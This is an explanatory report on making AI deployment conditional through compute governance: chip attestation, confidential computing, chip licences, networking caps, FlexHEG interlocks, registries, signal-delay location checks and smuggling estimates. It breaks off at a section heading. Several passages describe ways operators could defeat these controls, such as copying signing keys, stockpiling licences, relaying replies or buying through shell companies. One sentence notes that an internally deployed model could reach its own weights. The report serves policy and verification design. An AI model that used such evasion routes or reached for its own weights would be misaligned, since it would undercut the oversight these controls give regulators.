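# Compute controls, verification, licensing and insurance as conditions for deploying advanced AI

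## What it means to make deployment conditional, and why computing power is used for it

A deployment condition is a rule that lets someone put an AI system to use only after showing that a requirement has been met. The developer may have to show that the system passed certain tests, that it runs on the machines and in the place the developer claims, that rivals follow the same rule, or that there is money to pay for any harm the system causes. Many of the enforcement methods researchers have proposed act on *compute*, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. This hardware consists mainly of *AI chips*, processors built for training and running large models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres.

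### The parts of a condition

A condition has a trigger, a requirement, evidence and a consequence. The trigger determines which systems the rule covers and when. The requirement is what must be true of the system. The evidence is what the developer produces, or an outsider collects, to show that the system meets the requirement. The consequence is what happens if the evidence is missing or bad.

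*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule for conditional deployment. Developers would have to test each new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) for how much it widens access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results indicate an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it and confirm the reduction with further tests before deploying the model at large scale.

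The rule has four parts, illustrated here with invented details. The trigger is that a developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and wants to serve it from several thousand chips. The requirement is that the model score below an agreed level on the weapons tests. As evidence, the developer submits the results and a record tying them to the exact model that customers will use. The consequence, if the score is too high or the record is missing, is that the launch does not go ahead, because either an authority withholds permission or the company renting out the chips refuses the job.

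Any of these parts can fail even if the others work. A regulator may prove that a model scored below the agreed level without knowing whether that level prevents people from obtaining weapons. Baker and colleagues treat writing good technical rules as a separate, unsolved problem. Even excellent tests don't help with a model that the testers don't know exists. And a finding of non-compliance doesn't stop anyone until someone acts on it, so Baker and colleagues separate verification from enforcement. States made the same division in nuclear non-proliferation, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council.

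Researchers call the party that claims to comply the *prover* and the party that checks the claim the *verifier*, terms borrowed from computer security. A prover may be a company facing a regulator, or a government facing another government. A *declared workload* is a computation that the prover has reported and that the verifier can check against the record. *Undeclared compute* is chips, or hours on chips, that the verifier does not know about. The verifier has to check declared workloads and also look for undeclared compute, because true declarations prove little if the prover runs forbidden work at a site it has not disclosed.

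### Training, inference and deployment

An advanced AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During *training*, chips pass enormous amounts of data through the model and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. *Inference* means running the finished model, which answers a request one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually refine the model between these stages, for instance with human feedback, but this typically takes much less compute than the main training run, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

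*Deployment* is putting a model to use. It is external when outside customers reach the model through an app or a paid connection, and internal when the developer's own staff use it, say to write code or run experiments. A rule triggered by public release misses internal use. Sastry and colleagues warn that internal use may carry greater risks, because a model inside the company can more easily reach private code and data, including its own weights. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the EU's AI Act covers internally deployed systems, with narrow exceptions, but the means of applying its duties at the point where the model runs remain undeveloped.

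### The case for compute

Data, algorithms and compute are the technical inputs to an AI model, and skilled people put them together. Sastry and colleagues compare how easily these inputs can be regulated and find that compute is the easiest, for four reasons.

Large numbers of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling, and it sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a power contract. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds them can deny others access, if necessary by disconnecting the power, and two users cannot have the same computing time. An algorithm or data set is easy to copy once published, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their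 speed and memory, but there is no comparable measure of a research team's talent.

The last reason for using computing power is that few firms make the chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs. These figures are some years old, and the shares could shift.

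The same comparison covers the trained model itself, which scores low on detectability and quantifiability. The model is a file, and deployment conditions that rely on hardware govern it indirectly, through the chips it needs to run. Knowing who has large numbers of chips helps regulators set the trigger and gather the evidence, and the power to withhold chips gives them a consequence to impose.

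A year later the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* took up the same four properties and added a fifth argument, that frontier AI requires compute, since the amount used in training had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The board consists of independent scientists who advise the Secretary-General, and its brief does not state a UN position. The brief focuses on rivals who need to check each other's claims. It holds that outsiders could verify some things now or soon, including the amount of compute, its split between training and inference, and its rough location, but that nobody can yet reliably verify the inner workings of a model. Experts disagreed widely about whether hardware features could make verification between states possible. Optimists estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it was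 impossible.

The brief is better read as an endorsement of the argument than as independent support for it, because it cites Sastry and colleagues and is based on a roundtable that included two of Sastry's co-authors, Miles Brundage and Robert Trager.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) warns that using compute as a shorthand for frontier capability leaves strategic blind spots. It traces the shorthand partly to officials having a single, easily understood number, and partly to their being able to inspect and license chips. Sastry and colleagues partly agree, conceding that narrow models can be dangerous on little compute and that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a general model can do.

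Compute also becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even at a factor of 3, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years. This mainly weakens compute as a trigger, because a fixed threshold, which some laws use, becomes outdated. Ansari would keep such a threshold only as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look. Chips remain useful for collecting evidence and imposing consequences as long as the models that matter need data centres to run.

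Another weakness is that regulators have so far mostly relied on developers' own compute figures, even though chips can be counted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a companion survey, finds that the EU, US and UK regimes all used self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

### What it takes to train a model and to run one

How well chips work as a lever on deployment is partly a matter of arithmetic. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, and engineers state a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they reach 40% of the peak:

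10^26 FLOP ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer with 30,000 such chips finishes in about 96 days. The largest training runs now use more computing power than this example. When Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, compiled its summary, the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimates that training compute is growing roughly fivefold a year.

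Running the model is far cheaper. Each token costs about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters, those that the model uses for that token: one multiplication and one addition for each. With N = 10^11 a token costs 2 × 10^11 FLOP. If a chip manages 10^14 useful FLOP/s while serving customers, it produces

10^14 FLOP/s ÷ (2 × 10^11 FLOP per token) = 500 tokens per second.

The assumed speed is only a tenth of the chip's peak, and Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, explains why inference runs so far below it. Besides doing the sums, the chip has to read the weights from memory. In his simplest case, one chip and short requests, the time for each step is whichever of these is longer:

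pN ÷ B (reading the weights) or 2Nb ÷ C (arithmetic),

where p is the number of bytes per weight, B the memory speed, b the number of requests handled together and C the chip's peak speed. At two bytes per weight the example model takes up 200 gigabytes. A chip that reads 3 × 10^12 bytes a second needs about 0.067 seconds to go through them, while the arithmetic for one request takes 0.0002 seconds. A single user would get 15 tokens a second from a chip that stood idle nearly all the time.

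Providers therefore answer many requests in one pass over the weights. Answering about 33 at once gives the 500 tokens a second above, but the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights only at about 333. In Erdil's illustration, a provider uses 15% of its hardware's capacity, so a tenth is a reasonable round figure. Many AI chips can't hold 200 gigabytes, so providers spread a copy of the weights over several chips, and the 500 tokens a second are then each chip's share of the output.

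Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, and Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* gives the same figure, compared with tens of thousands for training. Barnett's estimate is lower, with 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs needed to train a frontier model and only a few to run it. The table assumes 32 chips per copy and applies the example's numbers to clusters of three sizes.

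| Chips in the cluster | Time to train the model | Tokens per second when serving it | Copies running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 96 days | 15 million | about 940 |
| 1,000 | about 8 years | 500,000 | about 31 |
| 32 | about 250 years | 16,000 | 1 |

So a cluster far too small to train a frontier model can still run many copies of one, and each copy serves many users. A thousand chips would generate about 43 billion tokens a day. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as claiming that the company was then generating around 100 billion tokens a day. At the example's rate per chip, about 2,300 chips would match that.

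This point is somewhat weaker now that developers get better answers by letting a model work longer on each request. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* observes that this may reduce the number of copies a developer can serve at once. If a task takes a hundred times as many tokens, the thousand-chip cluster completes a hundredth as many tasks. Barnett adds that if a model becomes dangerous only with very heavy inference, the work may need large clusters, which a monitoring regime would already cover. Neither argument makes it easier to control small clusters running a model that is dangerous at ordinary settings.

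This asymmetry is the main reason Sastry and colleagues want rules on development as well as deployment. A verifier may notice 30,000 chips working for three months but will struggle to find 32, and anyone who steals or downloads the weights can run them out of its sight. A small deployment could still do great harm. If one copy helped to design a pathogen, the design could then spread without the model. Barnett goes further, concluding that governments should prevent catastrophically dangerous models from being trained at all, because no state could convince another that it had deleted every copy.

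Conditions on deployment can still cover a large share of AI use, because most AI compute goes into inference and popular services need thousands of chips in data centres that belong to a few known companies. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to deployments that use thousands of high-end chips over several months, and they admit that a frontier model may be dangerous even when deployed on a smaller scale. Even for these large deployments, how well the checks work depends largely on who is being checked. Ansari counts twenty mechanisms for governing inference and finds commercial technology in production for fifteen, but rates none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself and wants to cheat.

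### The questions a condition must answer

Suppose the developer in the weapons-test example now has a finished model, a good test report and a launch date. Before anyone can rely on the report, someone has to know where the developer's chips are and what they are running, since a second, untested model could be running elsewhere. They also have to know that the model customers are using is the one the testers examined. The developer will ask whether its rivals at home and abroad are following the same rule, because it loses business or military advantage if they are not. Some person or body must have the authority to refuse deployment, the access needed to make that decision and the power to enforce it. Someone must also pay for any damage the model does despite passing every test.

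## Controls built into AI chips

The chip that runs a model could supply some of this evidence, and in stricter designs it would stop working if the evidence was missing. Researchers use the term *hardware-enabled mechanisms* for functions in an AI chip, or in a device attached to it, that report how people use the chip or limit what they can do with it. Simple versions are already in commercial use. According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, Google uses one to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and Apple uses one to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone.

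Google's check protects the owner of the hardware against intruders. A check used as a condition for deployment has to work against the owner, who has physical access to the chip and may have strong reasons to cheat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes protection against physical tampering essential, whereas much past work on chip security aimed to protect the user. The report came out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It covers mechanisms that report what a chip has run, limit its networking, check its location, or stop it from working without a licence.

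### Attestation

In *attestation*, a chip produces a digitally signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. Only the signer's private key, which stays secret, can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The process has five steps.

1. During manufacture the chip generates its pair of keys, and the private key never leaves it. The maker signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. O'Gara and colleagues prefer this to copying in a key from outside, because a second copy could survive elsewhere.
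2. When the chip starts, *secure boot* checks the signature on its firmware, the low-level software that operates the hardware. If the signature is wrong, the chip does not start.
3. The chip measures the software it loads by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the software.
4. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The chip returns this number and the measurement, with a signature covering both.
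5. The verifier checks the chip's signature with the chip's public key and the certificate with the maker's public key. It then compares the measurement with a list of approved software.

The random number shows that the report is current. Without it, an operator could record a good report on Monday, load different software on Tuesday and send Monday's report again.

If everything matches, the verifier knows that a chip with a certified key produced the report after the challenge, and that the chip had loaded software with the approved fingerprint. In the weapons-test example, this would help show that the developer's servers run the program the regulator approved. Tying the report to particular weights also requires measuring those weights.

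Attestation does not show that the approved software is safe. Someone has to establish that by examining the software. Attestation also does not correct false inputs. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a secure signing module will put a valid signature on a corrupted measurement. One chip's report provides little information about a cluster, and they list combining reports from many GPUs as an open research problem. Chips outside the scheme send no reports. Attestation also depends on keeping the private key secret, since anyone who copied it out of the chip could sign false reports on another machine.

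### Confidential computing

*Confidential computing* means running a program in a protected part of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Cloud companies offer it to customers who do not want the provider to see their data. A regulator could use it to test a developer's model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the test questions. Keeping the questions secret would also make it harder to train the model to pass.

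Nvidia's H100 has circuits that encrypt the traffic between the chip and the rest of the server, which allows confidential computing on a single GPU. Large models need several GPUs, and the links between them would probably need encryption circuits of their own. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that the GPU systems of early 2025 did not yet support confidential computing across several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

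The encryption can slow the work down, but the owner is again the larger problem. Existing trusted execution environments have known weaknesses, and O'Gara and colleagues say the environments' physical security does not address the threat from an untrusted operator whom nobody inspects. Researchers have broken some protected hardware after gaining physical access to it.

### Chip licences

A *chip licence* is a signed, expiring file without which a chip will not run or runs slowly. It is unrelated to legal permissions such as export licences. Intel already sells similar licences, under the name Intel On Demand, that unlock certain functions of a processor. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed licensing as a tool of AI governance in 2024. They divide it into the licence, a meter, and a mechanism that throttles the chip when the licence runs out.

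The issuer, which could be a regulator or a company, signs each licence with its private key. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, so it can detect forged licences. Each licence contains a quota, a serial number and the identity number of one chip, so an operator cannot use it on other chips. To prevent replay, the reuse of an old licence, the chip stores the last serial number it accepted and rejects any licence whose number is not higher.

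The meter could count arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, energy or hours. James Petrie, who worked out a detailed design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), prefers clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. They are fairly easy to count and harder to tamper with, and they track the number of operations reasonably well.

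GPUs already count many of these quantities to help programmers find faults and improve performance, but users can reset the counters. A licence meter has to prevent resets and keep its value when the chip is switched off. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a *monotonic counter*, which can only go up and which survives a loss of power. Frequent writing wears out the flash memory that would hold the count, so the chip might save the count once an hour and use a small store of electric charge to save it again if the power fails.

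Take the cluster of a thousand chips that each serve 500 tokens a second, and suppose that a regulator licenses them by the month. If the chips run at 1.5 × 10^9 cycles a second, each of them needs

1.5 × 10^9 cycles/s × 86,400 s/day × 30 days ≈ 3.9 × 10^15 cycles.

The cluster generates about 1.3 trillion tokens with that quota. A week before the quota runs out, the developer applies for renewal and submits the weapons-test report for the version it wants to keep serving. If the report is good, the regulator signs a thousand new licences, one for each chip, raising the serial number from 7 to 8. The developer can bring the file into the data centre on a drive, so the chips need no internet connection and the scheme is usually called offline licensing.

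Without a good report, the regulator signs nothing, and on day 30 the meters reach their limit and the chips shut down or slow down. At a tenth of its normal speed, the cluster would still produce 4.3 billion tokens a day, so a condition meant to stop a deployment needs a full shutdown.

The choice of unit affects what the developer can do with the quota. In the running example, a chip performs 10^14 useful operations a second when serving the model and 4 × 10^14 when training one. A quota of operations that lasts 30 days of serving would last only 7.5 days of training, while a quota of clock cycles would last 30 days for either use. A regulator that wanted to permit serving and discourage training on the same chips would therefore count operations.

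The length of the quota also matters, because in this simple design the regulator cannot revoke a licence once a chip has accepted it. If the regulator learns of a problem the day after renewal, it has to wait until the quota runs out.

| Quota | Longest wait before the cluster stops | Tokens generated in that time | Licences to issue each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 43 billion | 365,000 |
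| 30 days | 30 days | 1.3 trillion | about 12,000 |
| 90 days | 90 days | 3.9 trillion | about 4,000 |

These waits assume that the chips run continuously. A quota of clock cycles does not shrink while a chip is off, so an operator could save up licences and use them later. To prevent this, O'Gara and colleagues propose putting a tamper-resistant clock in the chip and an expiry date in the licence. They do not specify how long a quota should last or how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips.

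A licence of this kind applies to the chip, whatever model it runs. The chips in the example cannot distinguish the tested model from an untested one, so the regulator relies on the developer's fear of losing the next licence. The advantage over monitoring large clusters is that every chip has its own meter, so the condition applies to 32 chips as well as to 30,000, provided that they all have the feature.

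### Limits on networking

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly over fast links, so a rule could also limit which chips connect to each other. Kulp and colleagues proposed the *fixed set*, in which the maker assembles chips into a pod with full-speed links inside it and slow connections to anything outside. An *adjustable cap* would let owners connect chips freely up to a number that a regulator sets. The chips would check each other's cryptographic identities before exchanging data, and only the regulator or another trusted body could authorise a higher cap.

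Encryption could enforce such limits. If chips encrypt everything they send over their links, only chips with the right keys can use the data, and whoever distributes the keys controls the cluster's size. Developers also have a reason to want this encryption, because it would protect their model weights from eavesdroppers. Fixed sets of chips are harder to maintain, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and O'Gara and colleagues have not settled how an owner could securely add a replacement.

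These limits do more to control training than deployment. At the speeds assumed above, a pod of 256 chips would need about 31 years to perform 10^26 operations. The same pod could run eight copies of a finished model, at 32 chips each, and generate 128,000 tokens a second. A cap low enough to prevent that would make the chips useless for running any model of that size, including those that had passed their tests.

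Networking limits may also become less effective at restricting training, because developers are learning to train over slower links. O'Gara and colleagues add that a few compromised chips could be enough to connect clusters that are supposed to be separate, whereas cheating other mechanisms would require compromising every chip. They expect distributed training to cause less trouble for licences than for networking limits.

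### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

Licence meters and network caps enforce particular rules, which designers would have to choose years before anyone needed them. Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put a small programmable computer next to each AI chip so that the rules could change later. David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, developed the original concept. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues turned it into a design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024) and revised the design in 2025.

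The small computer, called the secure processor in 2024 and the guarantee processor in 2025, handles all data and instructions going into or out of the AI chip, and can read, encrypt or block them. This *interlock* on the data path enforces the rules, because a job that breaks a rule cannot get its data in or its results out. The processors on different chips also exchange authenticated messages, which would let a verifier check a job that runs on thousands of chips. The resulting report could state that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations without giving the exact figure.

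The AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor share a sealed enclosure. If sensors detect an attempt to open it, a protective mechanism erases the secrets on both chips, including the private key that signs reports. It can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The 2024 design always disabled the chip after detecting tampering. The 2025 version makes this step optional and keeps the mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

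Chip controls can enforce deployment conditions most directly through what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. The developer's chips encrypt the finished weights so that only particular chips elsewhere can decrypt them, and those chips run the model only with the required safeguards in place. In the weapons-test example, the developer could send the tested model to a customer's data centre abroad, where the customer could use it privately but could not copy it or remove its filters. This gives much finer control than a simple chip licence, which cannot distinguish between models.

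FlexHEG chips could also run capability tests during training and block further training of a model that scores too high. Petrie and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to make such tests robust against a developer who trains the model to do badly on them.

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware. In the version meant for international use, the processor installs new firmware only if k out of n authorised parties have signed it. It also blocks the AI chip unless the owner installs updates at regular intervals, for example every three months. This keeps owners from staying on old rules or leaving security holes open. The parties can lengthen or shorten the interval as circumstances change.

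Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is technically feasible, though they are assessing their own proposal. In their interim report, they expected the research and development to take several years and were unsure how much security it would achieve. They were also working on a prototype made of off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Ansari notes in a hardware survey that nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic goes through a second processor, and that the whole mechanism fails if that processor fails or an attacker defeats it.

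### Time to build and chips already sold

Forecasts of when such controls could be ready differ widely, partly because they concern different designs. The most optimistic forecast, in Petrie's licensing paper, is that existing chips with certain fairly common security features could support a minimal licence scheme within a year, through a firmware update. O'Gara and colleagues say that significant changes to chip designs could take several years to reach production, and they see particular value in anything that owners can add to chips already in use. They do not rank the mechanisms or give dates.

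Ansari judges that on-chip metering still needs research and development, and cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full mechanisms. Getting those mechanisms into enough chips would then take another 4 years. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

The short and long estimates are compatible if the quick version only has to work with cooperative owners. Kulp and colleagues found that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power, and suggested adapting them for governance. Ansari considers this the cheapest route and the weakest against determined cheating, because firmware can access the counters. The survey suggests using the counters for domestic regulation of cooperative providers, and developing enclosed designs like FlexHEG for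 cases that need more assurance.

Petrie has also proposed spreading thousands of small off-switches across the chip, each checking licences independently. Each switch would take fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Nobody could defeat this design by attacking a single point, but it has no enclosure, so every switch is physically exposed.

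None of these designs covers chips that lack the necessary features. O'Gara and colleagues cite an industry count that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone, and each year of delay adds more. They assume that AI chips have a working life of about three years, so the old stock should matter less and less for training the newest models. It will matter for longer in deployment, because a few dozen old chips may be enough to run a model whose weights have leaked. A condition that relies on chip features would need another way to cover the older chips, such as a register of owners or inspections.

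Export rules could speed up the adoption of built-in controls. *Conditional export controls on AI chips* proposes that the US lower the number of chips that buyers in certain less trusted countries can get under a simplified procedure. Buyers could still get more, up to the original limit of 1,700, if the additional chips had a new "High Security" certificate. This would give manufacturers a commercial reason to build in the controls and buyers a reason to accept them.

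### Resistance to tampering

O'Gara and colleagues call hardware *tamper-proof* if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to alter it, and *tamper-resistant* if altering it costs more than some attackers can afford. An inspector can quickly and cheaply see whether someone has interfered with *tamper-evident* hardware, but the hardware does not prevent interference.

FlexHEG aims for enclosures that would withstand tampering by states. Ansari thinks tamper-evident hardware is the appropriate standard and compares it with nuclear inspections, which cannot physically prevent violations. Tamper-evident hardware is much easier to engineer. It also suits companies that could lose their reputation and legal licence, because they will usually want to avoid discovery.

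Tamper evidence works less well against other opponents. O'Gara and colleagues, following Aarne and colleagues, also consider attackers who will spend heavily and do not care who finds out. A broken seal would not stop them, and inspectors would not see it until they next visited the site. That delay is more serious for deployment than for training. Monthly inspections have a fair chance of interrupting a three-month training run, but a finished model could do its damage between two visits. Tamper-evident chips are therefore a good way to check whether a party has kept to a condition, but a poor way to enforce it if the party has decided to break it.

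Stronger enclosures have practical problems. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, but an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and its enclosure has to let the heat out. The enclosure also keeps technicians away from parts that need repair. False alarms are another problem in large clusters. If each enclosure gave one false alarm in a hundred years, a cluster with 30,000 of them would have 300 a year, and each might wipe a chip's keys in the middle of a job.

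An enclosure also has to work while the chip is in transit or switched off. Batteries could keep the sensors running, or the chip could derive a cryptographic key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those variations, so the chip can no longer reconstruct the key or decrypt anything that depends on it. The key-based method works without power, although O'Gara and colleagues treat the use of such protections on high-performance AI chips as a subject for research.

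### Control of the signing keys

Whoever holds the keys that sign licences and updates has power over everyone who owns the chips. A government could shut down a data centre by refusing to renew its licences for reasons unrelated to safety. A thief who obtained the keys could issue licences to anyone. O'Gara and colleagues warn that this concentration of power would attract attackers even if the agency in charge behaved well.

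O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls once they had established their authority to do so. Privacy concerns and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted. To avoid a similar outcome, O'Gara and colleagues would limit controls to the highest-risk hardware. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so nearly all chips would be unaffected.

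The main safeguard against abuse is to divide control among several parties. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that several parties could issue licences jointly, and that chips could reject any update that lacks international agreement. FlexHEG applies this idea to firmware with a k-of-n rule, which requires k of the n parties to sign an update. If five governments share control and four must sign, no three can impose an update, but any two can block one, since blocking takes n − k + 1 parties. If only three must sign, it takes three governments to block an update, but three can also force one on the others.

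The power to block updates is much greater if chips stop working without a new one every three months. Two governments that refused to sign anything could halt every chip in the scheme, including those of the other three. In their interim report, Petrie and colleagues propose that owners could always return to a permanently approved version of the firmware with only a few basic rules, such as a maximum cluster size. They intend this mainly to stop the parties from imposing ever more intrusive rules, but it would also protect owners from such a shutdown.

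The safeguard weakens deployment conditions because an owner with an unencrypted copy of a dangerous model could return to the basic rules and run it on a few dozen chips, well within any likely limit on cluster size. Controlled deployment would reduce this risk if the chips could decrypt the weights only under the stricter rules, but it would not help with models whose weights were already in circulation.

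Joint signing of licences and firmware also does not cover the key used for attestation. The manufacturer uses this key to sign the certificates that identify genuine chips, so anyone who controlled it could certify a counterfeit that sent false reports. Rival states would have to trust the manufacturer or monitor its production. Petrie and colleagues want the production of enclosures and secure processors to be monitored in a way that satisfies all parties. They believe random inspections and similar measures could achieve this, but they have not worked out the details.

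## Knowing where the chips are

Controls in a chip are useful only if the regulator knows that the chip exists and who has it. If the developer in the weapons-test example declares a cluster of 1,000 chips but also owns 32 unrecorded ones, it can run an untested model on those 32 without making a false statement about the cluster. It might have reported those chips as scrapped, or bought them through a shell company abroad. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) lists resellers, shell companies and cloud rentals as ways foreign users can use chips that Nvidia legally sold to someone else.

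### Registries, production records and inspections

A chip registry is a database that lists each chip's serial number, owner and location. The manufacturer creates the entry, and owners report each later sale, move or disposal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying international AI agreements and finds a location registry in seven. Some governments are moving towards partial registries. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

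Registries are easiest to start at the factory, because TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. Each chip model uses a fixed number of memory stacks, so the registry could also check the chip makers' counts against the memory makers' sales.

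For chips already sold, the registry would have to rely on sales records and owners' declarations. Public information already identifies many of the owners. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. At 32 chips per copy, those could run about 31,000 copies of the model in the running example.

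It is also much easier to find out who owns the chips than which building they are in. Epoch has identified the sites of only about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large data centres.

Inspectors can check a registry by visiting. Counting the processors in the racks is not enough, because an operator could fill the gaps with broken or cheaper ones. An inspector could instead pick serial numbers at random and have those chips identify themselves by attestation. If m chips out of N are missing, the chance that a sample of n includes none of them is roughly

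(1 − m/N)^n.

If 32 chips are missing from 1,000, an inspector has to check about 90 to have a 95% chance of discovering the loss. In a large data centre with 30,000 chips, the inspector would have to check about 2,800, so the same small theft is much harder to find. An inspection also shows only where the chips were that day.

### Checking location by signal delay

A delay-based check estimates a chip's location between visits. A *landmark*, a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip the same kind of challenge as in attestation and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

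greatest possible distance = 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A reply after 10 ms means the signal spent at most 5 ms travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark.

The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance, because cables rarely run straight, routers hold traffic in queues, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. A chip in the next street could take 10 ms to answer. All these delays make the chip look farther away than it is, so an operator cannot make a distant chip look close by slowing the reply, and a slow reply does not prove that anyone has moved the chip.

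How much a time limit proves depends on where the landmark is. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 ms is not in Hainan or mainland China. The same reply to a landmark in Bangkok would not rule out China, because the southern tip of Yunnan province is only about 830 km away. The verifier would need a reply within about 8 ms to rule out Yunnan.

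Using several landmarks narrows the area. A single 10 ms reply puts the chip in a circle of 3.1 million square kilometres. If two landmarks 1,400 km apart each get a reply in 10 ms, the chip must be where their circles overlap, an area of about 590,000 square kilometres. Extra landmarks also help when one has a slow connection or stops working. To get tight limits on a chip's location, someone has to run trusted servers fairly close to every large data centre.

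A careful verifier would also allow for faster links. Radio signals and lasers travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so an operator with such a link could answer within 10 ms from up to 1,500 km away. Copying the chip's private key is the more serious way to cheat, because a computer near the landmark could then sign the replies while the chip worked in another country.

A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond to a landmark, and the lack of a response does not show whether it is in a warehouse, waiting for repair or on its way to a smuggler. Regulators could require every registered chip to respond once a month and send inspectors to look for those that do not. A smuggler would still have up to a month's head start, and if the chip never went online again, the check would show that it was missing but not where it went.

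### Estimates of smuggling

Published figures on chip smuggling to China measure different things, and none of those below counts smuggled chips. When the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal exports, the office of its sponsor, Mike Rounds, cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The total of at least $800 million is a minimum because it covers only networks that have been discovered. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, so that case alone may exceed the total.

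Culper Research, a short-seller, which profits if the companies it criticises lose value, gives a much higher figure. In a document published by the Senate Banking Committee, Culper alleges that China was behind more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal year 2026. The figure combines smuggling with sales to intermediaries in Southeast Asia, some of whom may have been renting out chips in ways the US then allowed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said there is no evidence of any diversion.

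Even the lowest figure matters for deployment. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, one $100 million deal buys about 3,300 chips, enough to run about 100 copies of the model in the example.

### The Chip Security Act

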